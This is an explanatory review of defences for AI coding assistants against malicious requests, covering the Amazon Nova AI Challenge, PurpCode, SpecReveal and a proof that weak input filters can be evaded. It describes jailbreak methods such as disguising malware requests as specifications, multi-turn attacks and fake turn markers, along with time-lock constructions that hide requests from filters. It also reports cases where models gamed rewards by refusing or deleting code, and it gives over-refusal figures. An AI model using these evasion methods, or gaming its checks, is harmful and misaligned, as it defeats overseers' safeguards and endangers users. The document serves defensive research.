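The output classifier was much less accurate than its headline figure suggests. On code that the generator wrote in the tournaments, the classifier agreed with CodeGuru 88% of the time, but it missed 34% of the vulnerable samples and had a false positive rate of 10%.

These three figures imply that roughly 8% of the samples were vulnerable, though this and the counts below are approximate because the published rates are rounded. Out of 1,000 samples, about 83 would be vulnerable, and the classifier would flag 55 of them and miss 28. It would also flag about 92 of the 917 safe samples, so fewer than four in ten of its flags would be right. Accuracy is a poor measure when most code is safe, because a classifier that declared all code safe would have been accurate about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for this one, without catching any vulnerable code.

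The false alarms matter less here than they would in front of the generator, where they would lead to refusals. When the classifier flags a safe program, the user waits longer and receives a rewritten version, which may be no worse than the original. The missed flaws are more serious, since more than a third of the vulnerable code passed the check, and a user might trust that code more because it passed.

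### The final and the second year

Four attacking and four defending teams reached the 2025 final, held in Santa Clara, California, in June. After another automated tournament, eight experts working in pairs attacked the assistants by hand and tested their usefulness. They then chose the winners based on both rounds. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reported that a team from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won the defending prize. That team had trained its code generator to judge intent itself, as *PurpCode* describes.

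AlquistCoder came second. In an interview published by the Czech Technical University, *CTU's team AlquistCoder places second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge finals*, the team said it was hard to tell where the winner had done better because Amazon had not released detailed scores. The two teams also trained the same base model on different data and by different methods, and either difference could have decided the result. The ranking is therefore weak evidence in favour of judging intent inside the generator rather than in a separate classifier.

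For the second year, Amazon gave the teams a larger task. According to the University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's announcement, the defenders were to build agents that plan changes to a whole software project, write the code and check that it works. They would adapt Amazon's Nova models and could use versions from different stages of training, which would let them add their own data earlier in the process. The organisers again planned to measure usefulness and safety.

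AlquistCoder was among the ten teams selected. The announcement by CIIRC CTU (2026), the Prague research institute to which several team members belong, does not describe any changes to the system. According to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, six tournaments were scheduled between March and August 2026, followed by a final in September and the announcement of the winners in October.

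An input classifier like AlquistCoder's is less useful in the new format, because the attacking teams had to find weaknesses in the applications that the agents had built. A classifier that reads only the user's messages cannot detect a flaw that the agent introduces several steps later.

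## PurpCode: judging intent inside the code generator

The main alternative to a separate gate is to train the code generator to judge each request before answering it. The University of Illinois team that won the defenders' prize in Amazon's 2025 competition did this with a method called *PurpCode*. The generator first writes an analysis of what the user wants and which safety rules apply, then writes the answer. The team used the method on the competition's 8-billion-parameter model and on open models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

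*PurpCode* adapts deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model a safety policy and then has it practise applying the policy to requests. Ordinary refusal training mostly shows a model which requests to refuse and leaves it to infer the rule.

### Learning the rules, then practising them

The first stage, rule learning, fine-tunes the model on worked examples. To produce them, the team gave a language model a request, a policy on what an assistant may provide, and notes on the programming flaws the request was likely to bring out. The notes were selective because the standard catalogue of software weaknesses has 943 entries, too many to include every time. The model had to identify the user's main goal, look for deception such as a feigned educational purpose, check any code the user supplied, and plan a safe answer. It could then comply, refuse, or refuse the unsafe part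 and help with the rest.

The model wrote eight responses to each request, and the team kept one that passed automatic checks. The code generator trained on these responses with only a short version of the policy in its instructions, so it had to learn to recall the detailed rules. The larger models wrote their own training examples, but the team judged the 8-billion-parameter model too small for this and used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to write its examples.

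The second stage is reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to each request, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Amazon's analyser CodeGuru checks for vulnerabilities, and test cases check whether the code works. Language models judge whether an answer gave malicious help or wrongly refused a basic question about security. An answer normally scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

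This scoring went wrong on tasks that tested for secure code, because the generator learned to avoid vulnerabilities by writing no code at all. PurpCode therefore gave secure code a reward of 1, a refusal without code 0.8 and vulnerable code 0. If the generator writes secure code with probability p, an attempt scores p on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below 0.8. A generator trained only on these tasks would learn to refuse a task that it could complete securely 75% of the time. The rest of the training counteracts this. For the 32-billion-parameter model, about 57,000 of the 143,000 prompts in this stage were ordinary programming problems or security questions, on which a refusal scored 0.

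### What the training changed

The team tested the competition model by replaying about 1,000 conversations from each tournament. In the third tournament's conversations, the model withstood 32.8% of attacks before safety training, 66.7% after rule learning and 81.3% after reinforcement learning. It withstood almost 98% in those from the first two tournaments, but the team had studied earlier attacks to improve its training data. Attackers in a replay also cannot change tactics when an attack fails, so live attackers would probably do better. The training had little effect on coding skill. The model's score on the organisers' short exercises fell from 57.6% to 54.1%, and its score on more realistic tasks barely changed.

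Those defence rates combine malicious help with vulnerable code. The team's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model separate the two harms.

| Test | Starting model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious help, tournament conversations | 96.1% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| No malicious help, Meta's cyberattack test | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Secure code, tournament conversations | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
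| Legitimate security requests answered | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% |
| Programming problems solved, first collection | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Programming problems solved, second collection | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

Almost all of the safety gain was in avoiding vulnerable code, the harm that depends least on the user's intent. The starting model already had the safety policy in its instructions and rarely helped with malicious requests, so there was little to improve there. Many of the tournament conversations were probably also attempts to get vulnerable code. Reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse on Meta's 1,000-task test, where failures rose from 9 to 38. PurpCode attributes this to randomness, but the increase is too large to be sampling error. The 32-billion-parameter model improved slightly on the same test, so the problem may have been specific to one training run.

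Disguised requests are a better test of whether the model can judge intent. The 32-billion-parameter model withstood at least 93.9% of each type of single-message attack, though Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) did slightly better on two of these types. When attacks approached their goal over several messages, the 32-billion-parameter model withstood 87.8% of them and Claude withstood 70.7%. A purpose that emerges gradually is evidently harder to detect, even for a model that reasons about the whole conversation.

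The results on secure code partly reflect the choice of analyser, because CodeGuru supplied both the training reward and the scores on several tests. But the 14-billion-parameter model also improved from 39.6% to 98.4% on a benchmark that uses a different analyser. It improved much less, from 48% to 52%, on a benchmark that requires code to be both secure and correct. The scores there are consistent with a test of only 25 tasks, which would make the improvement a single task. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48% on the same benchmark, far below Claude Sonnet 4 at 76% and DeepSeek-R1 at 84%. The team attributes the gap to the PurpCode model's weaker coding ability.

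PurpCode's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models became safer while still answering 97.9% and 92.7% of the legitimate security requests in Meta's test. The team also tested SafeCoder, an earlier training method for secure code, which did well on several security tests but answered only 26.3% of these requests. AlquistCoder refused 12.0% of requests in Meta's test, but the comparison is imperfect because its generator was smaller and the Illinois team used its own method of detecting refusals.

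But these rates depend on what the policy forbids. PurpCode's policy bans insecure code even as a teaching example and lists identifying vulnerabilities among the forbidden explanations of malicious activity. A security instructor who asked for an insecure program to show a class should therefore get a refusal, and the team would count it as correct.

### The checks outside the model

The Illinois team still put simple string filters around its competition model. The input filter looked for text imitating the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Attackers can use such text to make it seem that the assistant has already agreed to help. The filter also caught programming languages the rules did not allow. The output filter looked for 13 patterns that reliably indicate vulnerable code and replaced any answer containing one with an apology. Together, the filters raised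 the defence rate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

The team found that false positives in the output filter could make the system less safe. When the filter wrongly rejected secure code, attacks in later turns sometimes succeeded where they might otherwise have failed. This is a reason to keep such filters narrow. A more capable output classifier could cause the same problem if it leaves a mistaken refusal in the conversation.

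Purpl3pwn3rs, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two approaches more fully. Their system, described by Naik, Xie and colleagues in *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, has an input classifier, a reasoning model that judges the request and writes the answer, and a second reasoning model that repairs vulnerable code. Finally, pattern-matching filters catch common flaws. The team separated repair from writing because a repair model can use the whole program, whereas a model writing from beginning to end can use only the code written so far. They also worried that a single model with several defences would follow instructions less well.

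The input classifier was a copy of the competition's 8-billion-parameter model. It was fast because it only had to answer yes or no. On the team's test it caught 69.8% of malicious prompts, and 94% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. The test had nearly equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts, so the false positive rate was about 4.5%, though Naik and colleagues infer from the 94% figure that it was very low. If 1 request in 100 were malicious, only about one in seven flagged requests would be malicious. The team dropped the classifier for the final, when it had more computing power and no longer needed to save time by stopping obvious attacks early.

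When the repair model's reward depended only on whether the analyser found a flaw, the model learned to delete the whole program. So the team added a language model to judge whether each repair preserved what the program did. The final repair model fixed 85% of the vulnerable programs in a sample from the third tournament, up from 46% before reinforcement learning.

Naik and colleagues report that the complete system withstood 86.6% of attacks in the second tournament, the highest rate of any team, with a usefulness score of 97.5. It withstood 41.4% in the first tournament and 75.0% in the third. The rate fell in the third mainly because the system was too slow. It avoided giving malicious help in 96.8% of conversations and avoided writing vulnerable code in 89%, which together would give a defence rate of about 86%, but about 13% of sessions failed, mostly because the system ran out of time.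 The repair model had been writing very long programs, and the team later trained it to write shorter ones.

### Stating the intent first

Later work tested similar ideas outside the competition, with much less training. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, fine-tuned general chat models to state the user's intent before answering. The training data included 100 disguised harmful requests. A teacher model saw each one alongside its plain version and explained how the disguised wording led back to it. Another 500 examples did the same for harmless requests. The statements of intent did not label requests as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead the model to refuse a harmless one.

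One of their attackers repeatedly rewrote its request in response to the model's replies. The training cut this attacker's success rate from 88% to 19% against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 99% to 22% against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 98% to 40% against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. No attack succeeded more than 49% of the time against any of the trained models. However, an attack counted as a success only if a judge model gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so the rates omit less serious failures.

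Instructing the models to analyse intent, without fine-tuning them, was less reliable. The same attacker still succeeded 32% of the time against Llama, 60% against GPT-4.1 mini and 89% against Qwen. Fine-tuning changed scores on three reasoning benchmarks by between −4.8 and +1.9 percentage points. After fine-tuning, Llama and GPT-4.1 mini also refused fewer harmless requests that contained alarming words. None of the usefulness tests involved writing code, so the effect on a coding assistant's usefulness is unknown.

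Dual Reasoning requires no training. In *Think Before You Code*, Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) give the model a template and one worked example. Before writing any code, the model must identify any harmful instruction, state how it will neutralise it, and list what the program has to do. They tested this on ordinary programming tasks with an added instruction to rename part of the program to an offensive word. They did not test it on malware or vulnerabilities.

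The best outcome was working code without the offensive word, plus a warning about the instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini achieved this on 17.6% of 820 prompts without the template and 88.7% with it. A short safety instruction raised this to only 40.0%. GPT-5.4-mini already reasons before it answers, so reasoning was evidently not enough without an instruction to check for harm. The share of programs that passed their tests hardly changed. Five other models also achieved the best outcome more often with the template, though one, CodeGemma, mostly stopped writing code on these prompts. The template made the input 4.4 times as long, but a request to GPT-4o-mini still cost less than $0.0003.

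The task suits the method unusually well because the harmful instruction is a single sentence, and the model can ignore it and still do everything else. The model couldn't do this with a request for ransomware, because the whole request is harmful.

### One model or two

Dual Reasoning shows that a single model can answer the safe part of a request, which an input classifier cannot do. If a user asks for help with a web server and adds an unsafe condition, a classifier can only flag or pass the whole message, but a generator that understands the problem can write the server without that condition. In one of *PurpCode*'s examples, the task called for a program that could execute arbitrary code, and the model wrote one that ran only approved snippets in a restricted environment.

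A model with this ability may still not use it. In another example, the user asked for a program that sends email and ignores security. *PurpCode* presents an outright refusal as the right response, although the model could have written a secure email program.

Another advantage is that the judge is exactly as capable as the generator, so an expert's question is less likely to be too difficult for it. The judge also reads the whole conversation, including the assistant's answers, which AlquistCoder's gate did not receive. This second advantage is weaker because a designer could give a separate gate the same text, though that would take more computation.

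The main disadvantage is that the same model must both resist the attack and write the code. An attacker who misleads it about a request doesn't have to mislead a second model to get the code. But a separate classifier adds protection only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Yeo and colleagues put two general moderation classifiers in front of Llama, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and their adaptive attacker still succeeded more than half the time against each. Neither classifier was designed specifically for requests about code.

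Training one model for both jobs can also mean that improving one weakens the other. When Naik and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning to their reasoning model using attacks from the third tournament, its coding performance fell by 10%. They then added coding tasks with their own reward, and the loss almost disappeared. PurpCode's small losses also suggest that the conflict is manageable, but a developer has to check for it again after every change to the policy.

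The model must also write its analysis before every answer, even to harmless requests. In the Carnegie Mellon system, these analyses averaged no more than 300 to 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the input classifier needed only one token.

Reasoning about intent may still help when a separate model does it, though. Yeo and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against untrained models and added statements of intent written by the trained ones. This sharply reduced the attacks' success against Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, but helped Qwen much less. A separate model could therefore write the statement and pass it to the generator, which could still answer part of the request. Yeo and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, using a classifier to decide when a model should analyse intent, which would avoid the delay for most harmless requests.

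### Why the competition does not settle the question

The teams used different training data and methods, and their scores are hard to compare. The official leaderboards are anonymous. Purpl3pwn3rs published its own tournament scores, but the Illinois team published results from replayed conversations, which can't be compared with live ones. AlquistCoder's team also trained its generator to refuse malicious requests, so the competition never tested a separate intent classifier on its own against a generator that judged intent without one.

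NOVA LINCS (2025), the research centre of one of the attacking teams, reported that the organisers chose the finalists on their research papers and presentations as well as their tournament results. The final combined another automated tournament with manual attacks and human judging. Purpl3pwn3rs did not finish first or second among the defenders, despite having the highest defence rate in the second tournament.

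A fair comparison would train two systems from the same base model on the same examples. In one, the generator would judge intent itself. In the other, a separate copy of the model would judge it. Both would face the same live attackers and the same harmless requests, with the same limit on response time. Neither the competition nor the later studies ran this experiment.

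## SpecReveal: restating a request in plain words before judging it

The best argument for a separate gate is probably that it has no program to write, which may make it harder to mislead than a code generator. If a harmful request looks like routine engineering, the generator may start solving the problem and fail to refuse, even though it would classify the same request as harmful if asked.

*SpecCloak* (Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is the fullest test of this idea in code models. It describes an attack that automatically rewrites harmful requests as engineering specifications, and proposes a defence, SpecReveal, in which one model restates the request in plain words and a detector judges both the original and the restatement.

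### What engineering wording does to refusal

The team tested five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 104 requests for malicious programs. It presented each request as a plain sentence and as a specification, with and without the words that revealed its purpose. With those words included, the models refused 74–100% of the plain sentences but only 0–9% of the specifications. Removing the words from the plain sentences lowered refusals to 38–66%, so the form of the request affected refusals more than its vocabulary.

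A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to give a usable answer. Of one model's 104 answers to specifications without the telltale words, 53 were garbled. The team also attacked eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, and ran the resulting programs in an isolated environment. The models refused only 10.3% of the 1,280 attempts, but 28.9% of attempts produced a program that ran and behaved maliciously.

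Asking for code may make models less likely to refuse, even when the request is not disguised. In an unpublished benchmark that *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* cites, thirteen coding models refused to explain harmful software more often than they refused to write it, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points on matched requests. Safety calls for the opposite, since working malware is usually more dangerous than an explanation of it. However, the models may simply have had more refusal training on requests for explanations.

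Chen and colleagues also looked for a cause inside their five models. A language model converts each request into a long list of numbers, its internal state, before it answers. Using harmless tasks, the team found the direction in which this state shifts when a request asks for code instead of an explanation or review. In all five models, harmful specifications shifted the state further in this direction than plain harmful requests did. The team then pushed the models' states in the direction that separated harmful specifications from plain harmful requests. Every refusal disappeared, and the models usually wrote code instead.

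This does not prove that a task-solving state causes the weak refusals. The team changed the answers using a different direction from the one that measured orientation towards code, and it acknowledges that it has not shown the measured direction to be responsible. In one model, random changes of the same size also ended 42 of 63 refusals and often garbled the output, so some of the effect may just be disruption.

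The specifications also differed from the plain requests in several ways, including their length, the setting they described and their demand for code alone. In a control on harmless tasks, asking for code without an explanation moved the internal measure by 0.17–0.49, while laying the request out in separate fields moved it by less than 0.03. The shift may therefore have come mostly from the demand for code alone. This evidence is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that engineering structure activates one channel in the model, which then suppresses the channel that drives refusal.

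If the demand for code weakens refusal, a separate judge avoids the problem because nobody asks it for code. But if the cause is the length or the setting, the judge could fail too, since it reads the same text.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The case for isolating the judge also depends on a model being able to recognise harmful requests that it fails to refuse. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* with 500 disguised harmful prompts on general subjects. They asked five open models whether each prompt was harmful, and separately gave them the prompt to answer.

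| Model | Called the prompt harmful | Gave a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% |

Greater capability did not close the gap between recognising harmful prompts and resisting them. The larger Qwen model called every prompt harmful but still gave unsafe answers to 79% of them. The larger Llama model recognised more of the prompts than the smaller one but resisted fewer. This test contained no harmless prompts, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100% in the first column.

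Measurements of models' internal states also suggest that recognising harm is separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal signal without reversing its internal assessment that the request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the signals for harm and refusal diverge in certain layers, or stages of processing, with a similar structure in five model families. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in code models fine-tuned on harmful data, which complied with harmful requests even though their internal states still clearly registered the harm.

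*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found exceptions, in which persuasive wording changed the internal assessment itself, so that the model registered a harmful request as harmless. A judge with the same weights, reading the same words, might well make the same mistake.

### How SpecReveal reaches a verdict

SpecReveal tries to undo the effect of the wording before the detector gives its verdict. An auxiliary model first reads the request and describes in ordinary language what the finished software would do. The detector, which can be any suitable language model, then gives the original request a risk score s_A and the restatement a risk score s_B. The system uses the higher of the two:

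s* = max(s_A, s_B).

The system rejects a request if s* reaches an upper threshold, sends it to review if s* reaches only a lower threshold, and otherwise passes it to the code generator. In the team's tests no request fell between the thresholds, so SpecReveal either passed or rejected every request.

Each request needs three extra model calls, one to restate it and two to judge it. The detector can judge the original while the auxiliary model writes the restatement, so the user only has to wait for two of the three calls. The operator does not need to retrain the code generator or access its internal states.

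### Detection and false positives

The main test used 100 attack prompts, sampled from 160 that the attack had produced against OpenAI's o4-mini, and 100 harmless programming requests from the same categories. The table shows how many attacks each of four detector models detected, followed by how many harmless requests it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Original only | Restatement only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
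| Llama 3 8B | 15 / 0 | 35 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 / 13 | 63 / 0 | 71 / 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 97 / 37 | 93 / 49 | 100 / 49 |
| o4-mini | 90 / 12 | 88 / 18 | 98 / 21 |

With o4-mini as the detector, the full system caught 98% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 21%. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 96.88%, which would be 155 of all 160 prompts.

Chen and colleagues report detection, not attack success with and without SpecReveal, but their records allow an estimate. Without SpecReveal, a judge model classed 69 of the 100 attacks as successful. SpecReveal flagged 67 of those. If the other two still succeeded, the attack success rate would fall from 69% to 2%. The 69% is probably too high, because the judge counted 107 successes in the full set of 160 and running the programs confirmed only 53. The 2% may be too low, because the attack was not adapted to SpecReveal,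 and a real attacker could try to mislead the model that writes the restatement.

Judging the original request and judging its restatement each catch most of the attacks the other misses. Judging the original missed 10 attacks and judging the restatement missed 12, but only two attacks escaped both, compared with about one if the errors had been independent. The errors overlapped much more on harmless requests. The two judgements wrongly flagged 12 and 18 harmless requests, with nine in common, compared with about two if the errors had been independent. Restating a request evidently does little to clarify a dual-use purpose.

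The categories of the false positives support this. Of the 21, 19 came from two categories with only 25 harmless requests between them. Many of those requests concerned network administration or background programs, which look much like their malicious counterparts even when described in plain words. On the other 75 harmless requests, the false positive rate was about 2.7%. Even at that rate, more than 96% of the flags would be wrong if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful.

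An operator could require both verdicts before rejecting a request. This lowered false positives from 21 to 9, but also lowered detection from 98 to 80.

In a separate test on harmless inputs, the full system flagged 19.2% of 104 ordinary requests and 17.3% of 104 specifications. Developers who write formal specifications should therefore be wrongly flagged no more often than those who write plain sentences, but both rates are too high for a gate that refuses every flagged request.

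### Letting the target model decide

In *Casting a SPELL*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler defence against their own attack, which automatically assembles disguised requests for malware. An auxiliary model extracts the essential intent of the request and gives only that to the target model. The target then decides whether to comply, so the system has no separate judge.

| Target model | Attack success without the defence | Requests rejected with it |
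|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 19.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 68.1% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 90% |

Each rejection rate comes from 40 prompts, so the 90% rate means four failures. The last model is called GPT-4.1-nano in the paper's discussion of the defence, so the two figures in that row may describe different models. Three of the six failures across all models were requests for programs that overwhelm a server with traffic. Such requests can look like ordinary network programming, so removing the disguise may not reveal their purpose.

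Huang and colleagues did not test the defence on harmless requests, so the high rejection rates are hard to interpret. An extractor that made every request sound malicious would have done just as well. A summary short enough to expose the intent will also usually omit details that an honest programmer needs, so a working assistant would have to give the target the full request once it had accepted the summary.

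*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this using the target model for every step. The model extracts one or more intents from the request, then responds to each after a short safety instruction. If it refuses any of them, the system rejects the whole request. Otherwise, the model answers the original. Under this rule, the system could often reject long specifications that are harmless. If a harmless request contained ten intents and the model wrongly refused each with a probability of 2%, the system would reject the request about 18% of the time, assuming independent errors.

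### What produces the gain

SpecReveal can change the deciding model's weights, its task and the text it reads all at once. The results for o4-mini help separate their effects. As a code generator, o4-mini refused 46 of the 160 attack prompts, or 29%. As a judge, it flagged 90 of the 100 sampled from those prompts. The weights and the user's text were the same, so the improvement came from asking for a verdict instead of a program. Part of the improvement may be greater caution, since o4-mini as a judge also flagged 12 of the 100 harmless requests.

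The benefit of a separate judging step depends heavily on the model. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B refused none of the 104 harmful specifications that lacked telltale words. When asked to judge similar prompts, they flagged 15%, 46% and 97% respectively, though Qwen2.5-Coder also produced 37 false positives.

The rejection rates in *Casting a SPELL* suggest that cleaner text can also produce a large gain without a separate judge. Cleaner text and a separate judge seem to be partial substitutes. With o4-mini as the judge, replacing the original text with the restatement lowered detection slightly, and using both texts added eight detections and nine false positives. The weaker judges gained more from the restatement. Llama 3 8B caught 20 more attacks with it than with the original, and still flagged no harmless requests.

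A capable judge may get much of the benefit without the extra step of restating the request. Chen and colleagues also tested Spotlighting, an existing technique that marks off the user's text and tells the model to treat it as data, not as instructions. With o4-mini as the judge, Spotlighting caught 94 attacks and flagged 14 harmless requests. The full SpecReveal system caught four more attacks but flagged seven more harmless requests.

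Whether judging needs a separate call is less clear. Ding and colleagues tried several sets of instructions that make a model assess a request and respond to it in one call. Only asking for the user's essential intention first had little effect on an attack that hides harmful requests in code, which succeeded 96–100% of the time without a defence and 84–98% with this instruction. Their own instructions, called SAGE, also tell the model to look for harm in innocent-looking tasks and specify what to do if it finds any. With SAGE, the attack's success rate fell to 0–2%.

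When the team removed the explicit rule for responding, the average success rate of two difficult attacks rose from 0% to 58% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose from 0% to 87% for Gemma 2 9B, but this figure exaggerates the harm because any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. On a second measure, most of Gemma's answers to one of the attacks scored as nearly harmless. Recognising harm evidently did not always lead the model to refuse, but a single call could connect recognition to refusal. *PurpCode* tries to build the same connection through training.

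SAGE changed the three models' scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by at most three percentage points. Those tests included no programming tasks or dual-use requests, so they do not measure how many legitimate security questions a coding assistant would refuse under these instructions.

A separate call need not involve a second model or much delay. In Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *SelfGrader* (2026), the judge can be the generator itself. It grades how malicious a request is from 0 to 9 and, in another call, how harmless it is. The system reads the probabilities the model assigns to the ten digits and calculates an average grade from each call. With equal weight on the two grades, the risk score is

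½(s₊ + 9 − s₋),

where s₊ is the average grade for malice and s₋ the average grade for harmlessness. A request with grades of 7 and 4 would score 6. Asking both questions should partly offset a model's tendency to find harm when told to look for it. Each call produces only one digit, although the model still has to read the request twice more.

These experiments give the least support to using a classifier with different weights from the generator. WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to detect harmful requests, caught only 27 of the 100 attacks in Chen and colleagues' test and flagged 25 of the 100 harmless requests, which is hardly better than chance. A separate model could still help when persuasive wording changes the generator's own assessment of harm.

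## A proof about weaker filters, and classifiers that also read the answer

Better training may fix a classifier that misses disguised requests, as WildGuard did. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that it cannot fix every failure. If a gate has much less computing power than the model it guards, a model can exist whose harmful prompts the gate cannot distinguish from harmless ones. The proof, which comes from cryptography, doesn't show how often this happens. Anthropic's experiments with its own classifiers are better evidence of how gates perform in practice, and they also suggest a way around the problem.

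### What the proof assumes

Ball and colleagues call an input classifier an input filter. Its designers can train it on real data and on the model's answers to test prompts, but the filter cannot inspect the model's weights while it runs. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, since a filter that rejected everything would be safe but useless. A simple language model, G, stands in for innocent users by writing the kind of prompts they would send. G's prompts must contain plenty of randomness.

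The proof covers filters that can do much less computation than the model. If the model can take t steps for each token, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were ½ and the model could take a trillion steps, the filter would be limited to about a million.

In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain why the filter should be weaker than the model. If the filter were as capable, an operator could use it and discard the untrusted model. Such a filter would also raise the same question of whether anyone could trust it.

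The theorem states that for any innocent prompt source G and any model M, there are an adversarial source G′ and a modified model M′ with three properties. First, each prompt from G′ hides a harmful request, which M′ answers as M would have answered the plain version. Second, M′ behaves exactly like M on almost all innocent prompts. Third, no filter within the budget can tell G′ prompts from G prompts with more than a small advantage over guessing.

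If d is the filter's detection rate on the concealed requests and f its false positive rate, the theorem implies that

d − f ≤ δ,

where δ is small. A filter that rejects 0.1% of innocent prompts therefore catches barely more than 0.1% of these harmful ones. Unlike identical sentences from honest and dishonest people, these prompts do contain the information the gate needs, but the filter cannot extract it in time.

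### Why the filter runs out of time

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a long series of steps. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the version used here in 1996. The setter multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who knows only n and r has to square r, square the result, and so on t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not help. The setter has a shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can first reduce the huge exponent 2^t to its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

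In a small example, p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, taking the remainder modulo 77 each time, and gets 16. The setter reduces 2^10, or 1,024, modulo 60 to get 4, and then computes 2^4 = 16. With large primes, the setter's work hardly increases even when t is enormous.

To build a prompt from G′, the sender encrypts the harmful request with s as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request, after some adjustment, form a string of bits that looks random to anyone who has not solved the puzzle. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens. The sender runs G with this string in place of the random numbers, so the result looks like one of G's ordinary prompts.

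Anyone who knows G can recover the string from the prompt. M′ does this, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter could recover the string too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and an unsolved puzzle looks like any other random string. A fast filter that could pick out these prompts would also provide a fast way to break the puzzle, which the proof assumes does not exist. Restating the request in plain words, as SpecReveal does, would help only if the restating model had enough computing power to solve the puzzle.

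Ball and colleagues also proved stronger results for models that cooperate with the attacker, and a separate result for output filters.

| Setting | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter, no shared key | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Input filter, model and attacker share a secret key | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions |
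| Input filter, model has a public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
| Output filter | All efficient ones, even slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

Mathematicians usually treat a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, so the results with keys cover even filters more powerful than the model. The existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

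The result about output filters depends on an unusual kind of harm. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise, so their proof constructs both a model and a measure of harm that depends on solving a puzzle hidden in the answer. This measure represents harm that becomes apparent only when someone acts on the answer. Readable ransomware does not fit that description, but a program might if its purpose emerged only after it had run for longer than any checker could test it.

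### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that a vulnerable model can exist but, as Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, not that any model already in use is vulnerable, because the proof constructs a new model, M′, around M. The results do not apply to a system whose model has no mechanism for unlocking hidden requests, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents them as applying to any filter-based system.

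Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ is contrived, but argue that flaws that look contrived can be exploited in practice. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by exploiting a weakness that had seemed theoretical. Ball and colleagues also argue that an outside body that must filter a model without seeing its weights needs a filter that works for every possible model. This argument is strongest for a company that buys its code generator from a supplier it does not trust. A company that trains both the generator and the gate has less reason to expect a puzzle-solver hidden in the generator.

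Some evidence suggests that the gap in computing power matters for ordinary models. Quanta Magazine describes a much simpler attack, inspired by the proof, that obtained forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots, and attributes its success to filters that were too weak. However, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of their paper, describe the same attack as a failure of the safety training inside those models, so it is unclear how much weak filters contributed to its success.

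Small filters may still work against ordinary misuse, which the theorem does not rule out. A plain request for ransomware hides nothing, and most people who misuse a coding assistant will not have a cryptographer's skills. Even in the theorem's setting, M′ gives a readable answer to the hidden request, so a classifier that reads answers could still catch it. Hiding the harm in the answer as well would require the more unusual conditions of the result about output filters.

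The formal result also does not cover a filter that is smaller than its model by a fixed factor. AlquistCoder's gate, for example, had about a twentieth of its generator's parameters, a much smaller gap than that between t^ε and t. A fixed gap might be enough in practice, since nobody knows how to shorten the chain of squarings substantially, but relying on one requires a stronger assumption than the theorem does.

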